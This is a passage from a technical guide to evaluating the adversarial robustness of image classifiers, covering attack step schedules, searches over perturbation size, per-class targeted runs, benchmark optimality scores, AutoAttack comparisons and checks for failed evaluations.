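In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is the longest so that the attack has time to explore with large steps. To keep its initial step size at iteration 22, the attack must have lowered the gap in at least 17 of the 22 steps. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a longer run spends more iterations exploring. Its loss improves more slowly at first but ends up better.

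Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary projected gradient descent, using three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum, on the 43 L-infinity models described earlier. APGD beat the best of the six on 37 models with the score gap as the loss, on 32 with cross-entropy, and on 35 with the scale-free DLR loss. Because the best version was chosen separately for each model, APGD would have won at least as often against any single version.

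APGD lost mostly on defences that mask their gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best. When the gradient is unreliable, a smaller step doesn't help, but large jumps may find an adversarial example by chance. A run with large fixed steps is worth adding for such models.

### Searching over ε

A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the smallest perturbation if it runs at several values of ε. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses a search much like the one for c. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has seen both outcomes, then repeatedly tries the midpoint. It allows ten runs and 2,000 queries in total, or 100 forward and 100 backward passes per run.

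In the example, starting from ε = 0.1, the search goes as follows.

| Run | ε | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | fails |
| 2 | 0.2 | succeeds |
| 3 | 0.15 | succeeds |
| 4 | 0.125 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.1125 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.1063 | fails |
| 7 | 0.1094 | fails |
| 8 | 0.1109 | fails |
| 9 | 0.1117 | succeeds |
| 10 | 0.1113 | succeeds |

The result is within 0.2 per cent of the true minimum of 0.1111. The original τ schedule gave a result 9 per cent too high after 21 successful runs.

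The search depends on each run being correct. If an attack fails at some ε although a suitable perturbation exists, the search raises its lower bound and never tries a smaller value again. An early failure can make the final distance much too large, while a failure in the last run adds very little error. Rerunning attacks that fail early from a random starting point is therefore a better use of extra queries than adding midpoints.

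## Following the best wrong class or trying each class in turn

At each step, a non-targeted attack moves toward the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. In the example under L2, this leads it to B's boundary, which is 0.2 away, although C's boundary is only 0.12 away.

### Why the attack stops at 0.2

On the way to B, the attack lowers the four pixels in proportion to (4, 2, 2, 1), and the logits change as follows.

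| L2 length | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 1.82 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0.84 |

B's lead over C grows from 0.2 to 0.8, so C never becomes the best wrong class and its slopes never enter the gradient.

The end point is a local minimum. B's logit leads C's by 0.8 there, and the gradient of that lead has length 10.2, so B stays ahead of C for a distance of at least 0.078 in every direction. Within that distance, an image can fool the classifier only if B's logit is at least as high as A's, and no such image is closer to the original than 0.2. On the straight line from the end point to the nearest image on C's boundary, the score gap rises from 0 to 0.42 before falling back to 0. With the squared L2 norm and c = 0.10, the objective rises from 0.040 to 0.059 and then drops to 0.014. Gradient descent doesn't climb, so more steps or a larger c won't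 move the attack from the end point.

A fixed-budget attack has the same weakness. With an L2 budget of 0.15, projected gradient descent on the gap ends with A still 0.25 ahead of B, so the image counts as robust even though lowering pixel 4 by slightly more than 0.12 would fool the classifier.

### One run for each class

The remedy is to run the attack once for each wrong class t, with Z_y − Z_t in place of the score gap, and keep the smallest successful perturbation. In the example, the run for B ends at 0.2 and the run for C at 0.12, so the attack returns 0.12.

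Unlike in Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss, t only has to overtake y, and any misclassification along the way counts.

For a linear classifier, trying each wrong class t in turn always finds the smallest perturbation if c is large enough. An image that fools the classifier must give at least one wrong class a logit as high as y's. For each t, the difference Z_y − Z_t is linear, so the penalised problem is convex and descent finds the nearest image at which t's logit equals y's. With K classes, the smallest of the K − 1 resulting perturbations is therefore the smallest that fools the classifier. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, prove the equivalent result for fixed budgets and call the method MultiTargeted.

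They also simulated how often the ordinary attack misses, using a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Projected gradient descent on the gap, run from two random starts, found an error in 96.2 per cent of the cases where one existed. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the rate fell to 92.4 per cent, while MultiTargeted with two runs never missed. The ordinary attack did worse as the share of reachable classes shrank, which is a concern because a good defence leaves few classes reachable.

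### Is the non-targeted attack less accurate in practice?

Carlini and Wagner remarked, without giving figures, that a non-targeted attack is often less accurate than attacking every class. Gowal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support this. With equal numbers of gradient computations, trying each class lowered the measured robust accuracy of one model from 44.51 to 44.05 per cent and of another from 53.70 to 53.07 per cent. These are small gains over a very thorough baseline of 180 restarts with 1,000 steps each. On three ImageNet models, aiming at just the two highest-scoring wrong classes worked better than the ordinary attack. A network with denoising layers added as a defence looked more robust than the standard version under the ordinary attack, but not under Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack.

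MNIST was an exception. The ordinary attack reduced accuracy to 88.21 per cent and MultiTargeted only to 88.43. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model behaves much less linearly around its inputs than the CIFAR-10 models do. A single class can then have several local minima, so a new starting point may help more than a new target. On a smaller MNIST model that was closer to linear, MultiTargeted did better.

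Croce and Hein found the same pattern with APGD, the projected gradient attack that sets its own step size. They compared five random starts of the non-targeted attack with one run at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy, by as much as 12.5 points, in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They did worse on six of nine MNIST models. The targeted attack had nine runs against five, so extra computation may explain some of the smaller differences.

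Croce and Hein had to change the DLR loss for the targeted runs. If t has the third-highest logit, the numerator and denominator of the original ratio are the same. For class C in the example, the ratio is 1.2/1.2. It stays at 1 as long as the order of the classes doesn't change, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Their targeted version divides by Z_(1) − (Z_(3) + Z_(4))/2 instead and needs at least four classes.

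All these comparisons use fixed budgets, so a difference in perturbation size affects the results only when one method's perturbation fits within the budget and the other's does not. In the example, trying both classes shortens the perturbation by 40 per cent, but this would change robust accuracy only for a budget between 0.12 and 0.2.

### Targeted runs in the 2026 ensembles

Scionis and colleagues provide evidence based on distances. Their pool contains several minimum-norm attacks. Each can be run normally, with random restarts, or targeted at one of the nine most likely wrong classes. A greedy procedure allocates a fixed number of queries, choosing whichever addition brings the most improvement per query, averaged over 17 training models. The table, calculated from the published allocations, shows the share of queries used for targeted runs at three budgets and for random restarts at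 the largest budget.

| Norm | Targeted, 4,000 queries | Targeted, 8,000 | Targeted, 12,000 | Restarts, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0% | 35% | 43% | 42% |
| L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| L2 | 0% | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| L-infinity | 0% | 0% | 1% | 73% |

With few queries, adding a second kind of attack or a new starting point helped more than targeting a chosen class. With more queries, targeted runs took the largest share of the queries under L0 and L2, but very few under L1 and L-infinity.

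The L-infinity result seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's, since most of their comparisons used that norm. But they measured what targeting adds to a single attack, whereas the ensemble already combines different losses and solvers, which may lead to different classes without explicit targets. The rules of the procedure also put targeted runs at a disadvantage. A run at the fifth most likely class, for example, can't receive more queries than the run at the fourth, so even when a less likely class is the useful one, the procedure must give at least as many queries to every more likely class.

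### When the leading class changes

In a linear classifier, the leading wrong class tends to keep its lead. In the example, a small step towards B reduces A's lead over B 2.5 times as fast as its lead over C, and a small step towards C reduces A's lead over C ten times as fast as its lead over B. C could overtake B during a run only if C's slopes were steeper than B's and pointed in a similar enough direction, and B could not then regain the lead unless the pixel limits or the size term interfered. A small difference at the start can therefore decide the result. If C's bias were 0.3 higher, C would be the best wrong class at the original image, and the attack would go straight to C's boundary, which would then be only 0.09 away.

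Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss, by contrast, lowers the strongest class other than the target until another non-target class becomes the strongest, then lowers that one, and can alternate between the two. The simpler difference Z_y − Z_t avoids this.

In a neural network the slopes vary, so the leading wrong class can change repeatedly. Each change turns the gradient abruptly, while an optimiser with momentum continues partly in the old direction. This could waste steps, but the available evidence suggests that attacks which switch more often do better. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack called ACG, which adds a multiple of the previous search direction to each new gradient. With the score gap as the loss, ACG succeeded more often than APGD on 63 of 64 defended models. On about three-quarters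 of them, one run of ACG did at least as well as five of APGD. ACG also moved further at each step and switched classes more often.

Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, then modified ACG to move even further. The leading class varied more, and accuracy on all ten ImageNet models fell by another 0.10 to 0.34 points. Neither experiment isolates the effect of switching classes, because longer moves also help an attack escape local minima within one class. Even an attack that switches often may still miss the nearest class.

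### When one gradient outweighs the other

The score gap's gradient has two parts, one from the true class and one from the leading wrong class, which can point in opposite directions for a pixel. In the example, lowering pixel 4 reduces A's logit with slope 10, which helps the attack, but also reduces B's with slope 9, which hurts it. The net slope of 1 is correct however far the pixel moves, because the classifier is linear.

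In a neural network, the net slope may be correct only for a very small step. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, illustrate this with a single input that starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. The true class's logit falls steeply to the right, while the wrong class's logit rises gently to the left. The attack follows the steeper slope right to +2, where the classifier is still correct. Moving left to −2 would have fooled it.

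Ma and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 defences with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing only the loss. On four of the defences, raising the best wrong logit alone fooled the model more often than widening the gap between it and the true class's logit. Widening the gap worked better on a model with standard adversarial training.

Their attack, margin decomposition, has two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps it uses one part of the gap, raising the best wrong logit in one restart and lowering the true logit in the next. For the remaining 80 steps it uses the whole gap. A second version replaces the best wrong class with a chosen class t and tries every class in turn. The table gives the robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for the four imbalanced defences and for TRADES, a common form of adversarial training.

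| Defence | Gap | Gap, each class | Decomposed | Decomposed, each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 66.3% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Bilateral training | 61.5% | 57.5% | 39.4% | 37.0% |
| Sensible training | 60.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| TRADES | 55.1% | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.5% |

For TRADES, trying each class was enough. For adversarial interpolation, it still left the model looking almost 29 points too robust.

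Decomposition is probably not the only reason for the improvement. The attack that uses it starts with steps of 2ε. The attacks in the first two numerical columns were Ma and colleagues' versions of older methods, and the one that tries each class used steps of ε/10. Targeted APGD, which also starts at 2ε but doesn't split the gap, came within 1.6 points of the last column on all 17 defences in the study. Large early steps and a separate run for each class therefore seem to solve most of the problem.

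More restarts alone don't fix the problem. Against adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered the measured accuracy only from 72.5 to 70.7 per cent. Common checks for gradient masking didn't reveal the problem either. For example, many-step attacks beat one-step attacks and an attack with no effective size limit always succeeded, as expected when gradients aren't masked.

One cause is label smoothing, which trains a model to give every wrong class the same nonzero probability. This tends to flatten the slopes of the wrong classes' logits, so the true class's slope dominates. When Ma and colleagues added label smoothing to an otherwise undefended network, its accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent rose from 0 to 10.9 per cent, but margin decomposition still reduced its accuracy to 0.

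Ma and colleagues also propose a ratio that measures imbalance, but a high value doesn't prove that an attack will fail. The ratio includes only pixels where the two parts of the gradient have opposite signs, and compares the total slope where one part is larger with the total where the other is larger. In the example, the signs differ only at pixel 4, so the ratio is infinite even though the gradient is reliable. Running a decomposed attack is a better test.

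### How many classes to try

Trying every wrong class multiplies the number of queries by K − 1. A 500-step run takes 1,000 queries, so the full attack takes 9,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 999,000 on ImageNet. If the attack tries only a fixed number of classes, the number of queries doesn't depend on K.

At a fixed budget, trying a few wrong classes usually works almost as well as trying them all. Gao and colleagues ranked the wrong classes by their scores on the original image. Trying only the top three gave 99.1 per cent of the result from trying every class on CIFAR-10, in 34 per cent of the time, and 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, in 3 per cent of the time. Trying the top five gave 99.8 per cent on both. Ranking the classes by their scores on adversarial images instead helped little.

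Gao and colleagues save more time by stopping at the first class that succeeds. This is safe at a fixed budget, where one success is enough, but a minimum-norm attack must keep going because a later class may need a smaller perturbation. In the example, B ranks first and succeeds at 0.2, so the attack would stop before trying C.

For a minimum-norm attack, it may be better to rank the classes by the estimated distance g/‖v‖_q from the dual-norm formula, which puts C first in the example. Computing this distance takes one backward pass per class, and on ImageNet the attacker can compute it for just the 20 or so highest-scoring classes. The formula is exact only for linear classifiers, so the attacker should use it to order the runs, not to replace them.

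A reasonable routine is to run the non-targeted attack once, then target the three most promising classes and keep the smallest successful perturbation. If the targeted runs find smaller perturbations for many images, it's worth extending the search to nine classes. Random starts are a better use of extra queries when the model is strongly non-linear, as on MNIST, or when the norm is L1 or L-infinity and the evaluation already combines several attacks. For a nearly linear model under L2, a targeted run is more dependable. In the example, a single run aimed at C always reaches it, but five random starts can miss it.

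## Judging whether the attack came close to the smallest perturbation

An attack gives the length of the perturbation it found, but not how much shorter a successful one could be. The example classifier is simple enough that a formula gives the minimum L2 distance, which is 0.12, while the non-targeted L2 attack ends at 0.2. Nobody has such a formula for neural networks in general. Researchers have calculated exact minimum distances for very small networks. For larger ones, they compare each attack's result with the best result from many attacks.

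### Exact minimum distances on a small network

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, a program that proves properties of ReLU networks. Given an image, a wrong class and a distance, Reluplex either proves that no input within that distance receives the wrong class or returns an input that does. A binary search then narrows down the smallest distance at which such an input exists.

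The L-infinity attack on the example classifier, for instance, stopped at 0.122, so the search would start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.122. Reluplex would prove that no error exists within 0.061, then 0.091, then 0.107, and would find one within 0.114. After seven rounds the bounds would be less than 0.001 apart, the precision Carlini and colleagues used.

They trained a small MNIST network with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and 97 per cent accuracy, and a second version with adversarial training. For ten images, they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack towards each of the nine wrong classes, then searched for the true minimum. Many of the 90 searches for each network and norm ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished. Its last column averages the gaps of the individual searches, so it differs from the gap between the two mean distances.

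| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Mean minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack's perturbations were therefore about 12 per cent from the minimum under L-infinity on both networks. The 6 per cent figure for L1 comes from the adversarially trained network alone, because Carlini and colleagues set aside the other network's L1 result, which rests on only six searches.

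Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent shorter than the attack's result. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21 to 47 per cent shorter, depending on the target class. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a poor local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true solution, gradient descent reached it. Random starting points didn't help much.

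If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly on that image for the others too. A non-targeted evaluation that tries all nine classes and keeps the smallest perturbation can therefore still overestimate the minimum, since all nine perturbations may be too large.

These percentages don't carry over to large models. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, and at the time programs could handle only a few hundred neurons. A larger network gives descent more opportunities to end in a local minimum, so the gap could well be wider. The sample for the small network is also incomplete, because more than half of the L-infinity searches on the ordinary network never finished, and those may have been the difficult cases. The 12 per cent is best read as an example of how close a good attack can get, rather than as a correction to apply to other distances.

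Exact distances also confirmed that adversarial training had moved adversarial examples further away on average, which a failed attack could not have shown. On 35 image–target pairs for which the searches finished on both networks, the training raised the mean minimum L-infinity distance from 0.039 to 0.165, although the minimum shrank for 7 pairs.

### Scoring attacks against the best known result

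For a network too large to verify, the best available substitute for the true minimum is the smallest perturbation that any attack has found. *AttackBench* compared 102 attack implementations this way on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per image. The benchmark recorded the smallest successful perturbation from any step, even if the attack returned something else.

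Its optimality score compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against ε:

optimality = (a · ε₀ − area for the attack) / (a · ε₀ − area for the best result).

Here a is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. The best result uses the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which this result leaves no image correctly classified. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 100 per cent if it matches the best result on every image and 0 if it finds no successful perturbation within ε₀. Its overall score is the average over models.

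Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations for them are 0.12 and 0.3. An attack finds perturbations of 0.2 and 0.3. The areas equal the mean distances, which are 0.21 for the best result and 0.25 for the attack. With ε₀ = 0.3, the score is 0.05/0.09, or 56 per cent. Now add a third image whose smallest known perturbation is 1.0, which the attack finds. With ε₀ = 1.0, the score rises to 95 per cent, although the attack still finds 0.2 instead of 0.12 on the first image. The score is useful for ranking attacks on the same models and images, but a score of 95 per cent doesn't mean that the distances are 5 per cent too long.

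On CIFAR-10, σ-zero led under L0 with 98.4 per cent, and PDPGD led under L1 with 93.2 per cent. DDN and APGD tied for first under L2 with 92.9 per cent. Under L-infinity, APGD scored 97.5 per cent, and its version that targets several classes scored 97.6 per cent. σ-zero and DDN also led on ImageNet. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient, so its length doesn't determine the step size, and none uses a fixed step size.

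Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with an optimality of 62.5 per cent and a success rate of 86.2 per cent. The one-step fast gradient sign method, combined with a search over ε, had a slightly higher optimality of 62.9 per cent.

Those figures match the results for the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The version in another library, AdvLib, succeeded 99 per cent of the time but had almost the same average optimality, 63 per cent. Its optimality ranged from 94.9 per cent on one model to 0.6 per cent on another, where it fooled the classifier every time but with perturbations far larger than necessary. The benchmark didn't test Carlini's own code, so the results depend on how the two libraries implemented the attack as well as on the attack itself.

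The L2 attack did better. The table averages the benchmark's results across the five CIFAR-10 models, with DDN for comparison.

| Implementation | Mean optimality | On the undefended model | On its worst model | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 81.8% | 96.0% | 58.2% | 96.6% |
| Foolbox | 78.6% | 95.8% | 58.3% | 99.8% |
| CleverHans | 78.3% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| ART | 69.4% | 84.8% | 46.6% | 73.7% |
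| adversarial-attacks-pytorch | 64.8% | 65.3% | 44.8% | 79.5% |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 92.9% | 98.0% | 83.2% | 100% |

On the undefended model, three of the five versions came within three points of DDN. Most of the difference comes from the defended models. ART's version also computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one and wastes some of the passes it is allowed.

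### Is the 2,000-query limit fair?

Carlini's default settings allow nine runs of 10,000 steps, or 180,000 queries. This is 90 times the limit, so *AttackBench* had to cut the number of steps to fit in the whole search over c. Rony and colleagues' ImageNet results, described earlier, show how much this can matter. The benchmark's best result also comes from attacks under the same limit, so a full-length run could in principle beat it.

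The limit doesn't explain everything. The L2 attack scored about 96 per cent on the undefended model despite it. On the model where AdvLib's L-infinity version scored 0.6 per cent, the attack used an average of only 613 of its 2,000 queries, so it hadn't run out. The reduced settings may still have contributed.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that Carlini and Wagner's attacks are a poor choice for someone with 2,000 queries per image, but it provides little evidence about what they would find with 180,000. Someone who can run that many queries would probably do better to divide them among several attacks, because even a strong attack can fail on a particular model. For example, FAB scored less than 2 per cent under L2 on a defence with very irregular gradients, while APGD scored above 90.

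### AutoAttack and the 2026 ensembles

AutoAttack is the standard combination of attacks. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the DLR loss, FAB, and the black-box Square attack, one after another, at a single value of ε. RobustBench uses it to rank defences under L2 and L-infinity. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so it tests every defence the same way, and a defence's designers can't weaken the attack by choosing bad settings.

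This also makes AutoAttack inflexible. Scionis and colleagues point out that it gives only one point on the robustness curve and doesn't show how far the result is from the worst case, and that a user with more computing power can't use it to search more thoroughly. Their own ensembles, from July 2026, use the greedy procedure described earlier to divide 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries among several minimum-norm attacks. The team chose the allocations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

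The table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on those 13 models. Optimality is defined as in AttackBench, with the complete pool of minimum-norm attacks as the reference. A negative number in the last column means that the ensemble was the stronger attack, because it left the models with lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did.

| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, ensemble | Optimality at least as high | At least as strong at the usual ε | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
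|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest under L2. One ImageNet model kept 20.3 per cent accuracy against AutoAttack but only 15.5 per cent against the ensemble. Even with 4,000 queries, the ensemble's optimality was at least as high as AutoAttack's on 12 of the 13 models. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual ε. The study had no AutoAttack baseline for L0, where the ensemble scored between 98.1 and 99.8 per cent.

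The comparison of optimality somewhat favours the ensembles, because their attacks, unlike AutoAttack's, come from the same pool as the reference result. Scionis and colleagues also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten values of ε and drawing straight lines between the results. The comparison at the usual ε avoids both problems, but it favours AutoAttack, which searches at exactly that size, while the ensembles had to find small perturbations across the whole range.

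AutoAttack used an average of 192 to 7,006 queries per image, depending on the model and norm, to test one value of ε. The largest ensemble has a budget of 12,000 queries but produces the whole curve across values of ε.

For ordinary adversarially trained models, the ensembles work better under L1 and L2, and the two are about equally good under L-infinity. The ensembles are less suitable for a defence that may mask its gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. That kind of defence also needs a black-box test, such as AutoAttack's Square attack. The pool also leaves out Carlini and Wagner's attack, so we can't tell from the study whether adding it would help.

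### When defences change places

Which of two defences looks better can depend on ε. Under L2, the CIFAR-10 model C19 keeps 70.3 per cent accuracy at the usual ε of 0.5, while C9 keeps 58.9 per cent, but C9 overtakes C19 at larger values. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

They instead rank defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defence that, for each image, is as hard to fool as the most robust model in the study. C9 scores 60.4 per cent and C19 scores 59.5 per cent, so C9 ranks slightly higher even though it trails by 11 points at the usual budget.

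The total area, an average over all perturbation sizes, is useful for a general ranking, but a choice between two models should depend on the part of the curve that matters for the application. Someone who cares only about perturbations below 0.5 should prefer C19, whatever the total area.

An evaluator can also use the curves to save queries. More attacks can only lower a model's curve, because they can only find smaller perturbations. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model without running the other 8,000. C9 can be rejected this way when compared with C6 under L-infinity. This assumes that the established model's curve is accurate. If the attacks worked badly on that model, a stronger attack could still reverse the order.

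### Signs of a failed run

A large distance can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is broken. The table lists common signs of a broken attack, with a test and a first remedy for each.

| Sign | Test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Some images survive with no size limit | Remove the limit and count the failures | Change the loss or starting point |
| The search stopped too early | Double the number of steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
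| c is at the end of its range | Count the images for which every c failed or every c succeeded | Widen the range |
| The gradients are zero | Compute the gradient for about ten images | Use logits, or replace the layer that blocks the gradient |
| The model's outputs are random or erratic | Compare the losses of many nearly identical inputs | Average the gradient over many samples |
| The attack returns its last step | Check every step for successes | Save the best successful image |
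| The library contains an error | Attack a classifier with a known minimum | Fix the code or use another library |

Most of these tests come from two guides to evaluating defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists common mistakes and ways to detect them. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several of the checks into automatic tests and applies them to published defences. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since an ineffective defence could pass every check.

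#### Failure without a size limit

With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above chance, the attack has failed. The dataset provides another check. According to Carlini and colleagues, the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so an attack with a larger median distance has missed much smaller perturbations that cause errors.

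Pintor and colleagues ran attacks without a size limit on ten images for each of six published defences. The attacks failed on between two and all ten of the images for every model, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

Later results suggest that the size of the problem varies greatly. On the model where all ten images survived, Pintor and colleagues' APGD attacks left 90 per cent accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In Scionis and colleagues' study, both AutoAttack and the ensembles reduced the accuracy of a model from the same team to 0 per cent. On another of the six defences, Pintor and colleagues measured 64 per cent accuracy, and AutoAttack later measured 61.9 per cent on a model from that team. The models and test images may not be identical, but the difference between the two cases is large. If an attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation's size,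 that is a good reason to try other attacks, but it doesn't show how wrong the original result is.

#### Too few steps

Doubling the number of steps is the simplest test of whether a search has finished. For a minimum-norm attack, the two runs should be compared by the distances of their adversarial examples from the original inputs, because the success rate can reach 100 per cent long before those distances stop shrinking.

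Pintor and colleagues also propose a test that needs no second run. They record the lowest loss so far at each step and flag the attack if this value fell by at least 1 per cent of its total range during the last ten steps. The test flagged an evaluation of a defence that combines several diverse networks. The defence's designers had used only ten steps of projected gradient descent and reported an accuracy of 48 per cent, which fell to 0 with 100 steps.

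The right number of steps depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under a budget of 8/255 usually converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

#### A penalty weight at the end of its range

After the search over c, each image should have at least one value of c for which the attack failed and one for which it succeeded. If the attack failed at every value, the image may need a larger c.

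If the attack succeeded at every value of c, even the smallest may have been too large, which can make the distance larger than necessary. Starting the search at a lower value fixes this. The result is also suspect if an image succeeded only on the last run, because the search had no runs left to refine c. Counting the images in each group takes no extra queries if the program keeps the bounds on c.

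#### Gradients that are zero or too small

Defensive distillation is the standard example of vanishing gradients. Pintor and colleagues repeated the original kind of evaluation, and the model kept 95 per cent accuracy. When they computed the loss from logits instead of probabilities, accuracy fell to 1 per cent.

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The attack can run the model normally to get its output, but treat the compression as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This works because a compressed image is close to the original. Combined with a more suitable attack, the technique reduced the accuracy of one such defence to 1 per cent. The original evaluation had attacked the network without the compression and relied on the examples transferring to the full defence, which left accuracy at 85 per cent.

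Nonzero gradients can also be misleading. Running a black-box attack on the images where the gradient attack failed is a good way to detect this. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so the black-box attack should rarely succeed on these images. If it often does, the gradients are probably misleading. Even random search can be informative. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images and, after each success, trying only smaller ones.

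#### Random and erratic models

Pintor and colleagues test for erratic outputs by comparing the loss at an image with the loss at 100 random points within a distance of about 0.001. They flag the model if the average change is at least 10 per cent. The change was 100 per cent, the test's maximum, for a defence that randomly transforms each image, and 41 per cent for one that keeps only the strongest outputs in each layer. It was about 3 per cent or less for the other seven models they checked.

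Averaging the gradient over many nearby points recovers a useful direction. This averaging, more steps and a corrected implementation together reduced the accuracy of one erratic defence from 32 to 0 per cent and the other from 67 to 9 per cent.

If the model makes random choices, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing those choices first. An attack that still fails has some other problem. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually.

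When a model's predictions vary randomly between runs, a minimum-norm attack can report a distance that is too short. It checks thousands of images and saves the apparent success with the smallest perturbation, so it will sometimes save an image that fooled the model once by chance. The evaluator should run the saved image through the model many times and count it as a success only if it causes errors at a stated rate.

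#### Errors in the implementation

An attack that returns only the image from its last step can discard a successful one from an earlier step. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the projected gradient descent code of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and adversarial-attacks-pytorch 3.2.6. In their tests on the two erratic defences, the error hid successes on 23 and 33 per cent of the images. A wrapper that records every image the attack sends to the model, and keeps the best one, fixes the problem without changing the library.

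Other differences between libraries are harder to notice. In *AttackBench*, the original FMN code and Foolbox's version both succeeded on about 98 or 99 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under L2, but their optimality, averaged over the five models, was 89 per cent for the original and 54 per cent for Foolbox's version. Under L1, ART's APGD scored 26 per cent and the original APGD scored 91 per cent. ART starts each attack from five random points by default and the original from one, so ART's version used up its queries before it could search small values of ε.

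A linear classifier is a good test case because its minimum distances are easy to calculate. On the example classifier, a non-targeted L2 attack should return about 0.2, or 0.12 if it also tries class C, and an L-infinity attack should return about 0.111. A much larger result suggests an error in the code or its settings. An attack that passes this test may still fail on a neural network, so it also helps to run a second implementation on the same images and compare the distances for each image.

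### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the attack and to judge whether it was thorough. For an attack with a margin loss and a norm penalty, the report should state:

- **Norm:** which one, on what pixel scale, and whether the distances refer to rounded images. An L0 result also needs its unit, pixels or colour channels.
- **Threshold:** the value of κ, and whether a success means any wrong label or a lead of κ.
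- **Search over c:** the starting value, the number of runs, the rule for changing c, and how many images ended at either end of the range.
- **Queries:** the number of forward and backward passes per image, with the optimiser, learning rate, step limit and library version.
- **Restarts and targets:** how many random starts the attack used, how it chose them, and which wrong classes it tried separately.
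- **Results:** the number of images, the accuracy before the attack, the number of failures, and the full curve of robust accuracy against ε.

Robust accuracy measured on a small number of images is noisy. If a model's true robust accuracy is 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 test images and 1.6 points with 1,000.

An evaluation that uses several attacks should keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image and calculate the results from those. For example, if two attacks each fool the model on a different 50 of 100 images, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50 per cent. But an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image, so the correct figure is 0.

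A mean over the successes alone can mislead, so it's better to count each failure as an infinite distance and report the median. The median is finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

Plotting the full curve of accuracy against perturbation size ε takes no extra queries once a minimum-norm attack has run. Images the model already got wrong count as errors at every ε. The horizontal axis should extend until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack has failed on some images and the evaluation isn't finished.
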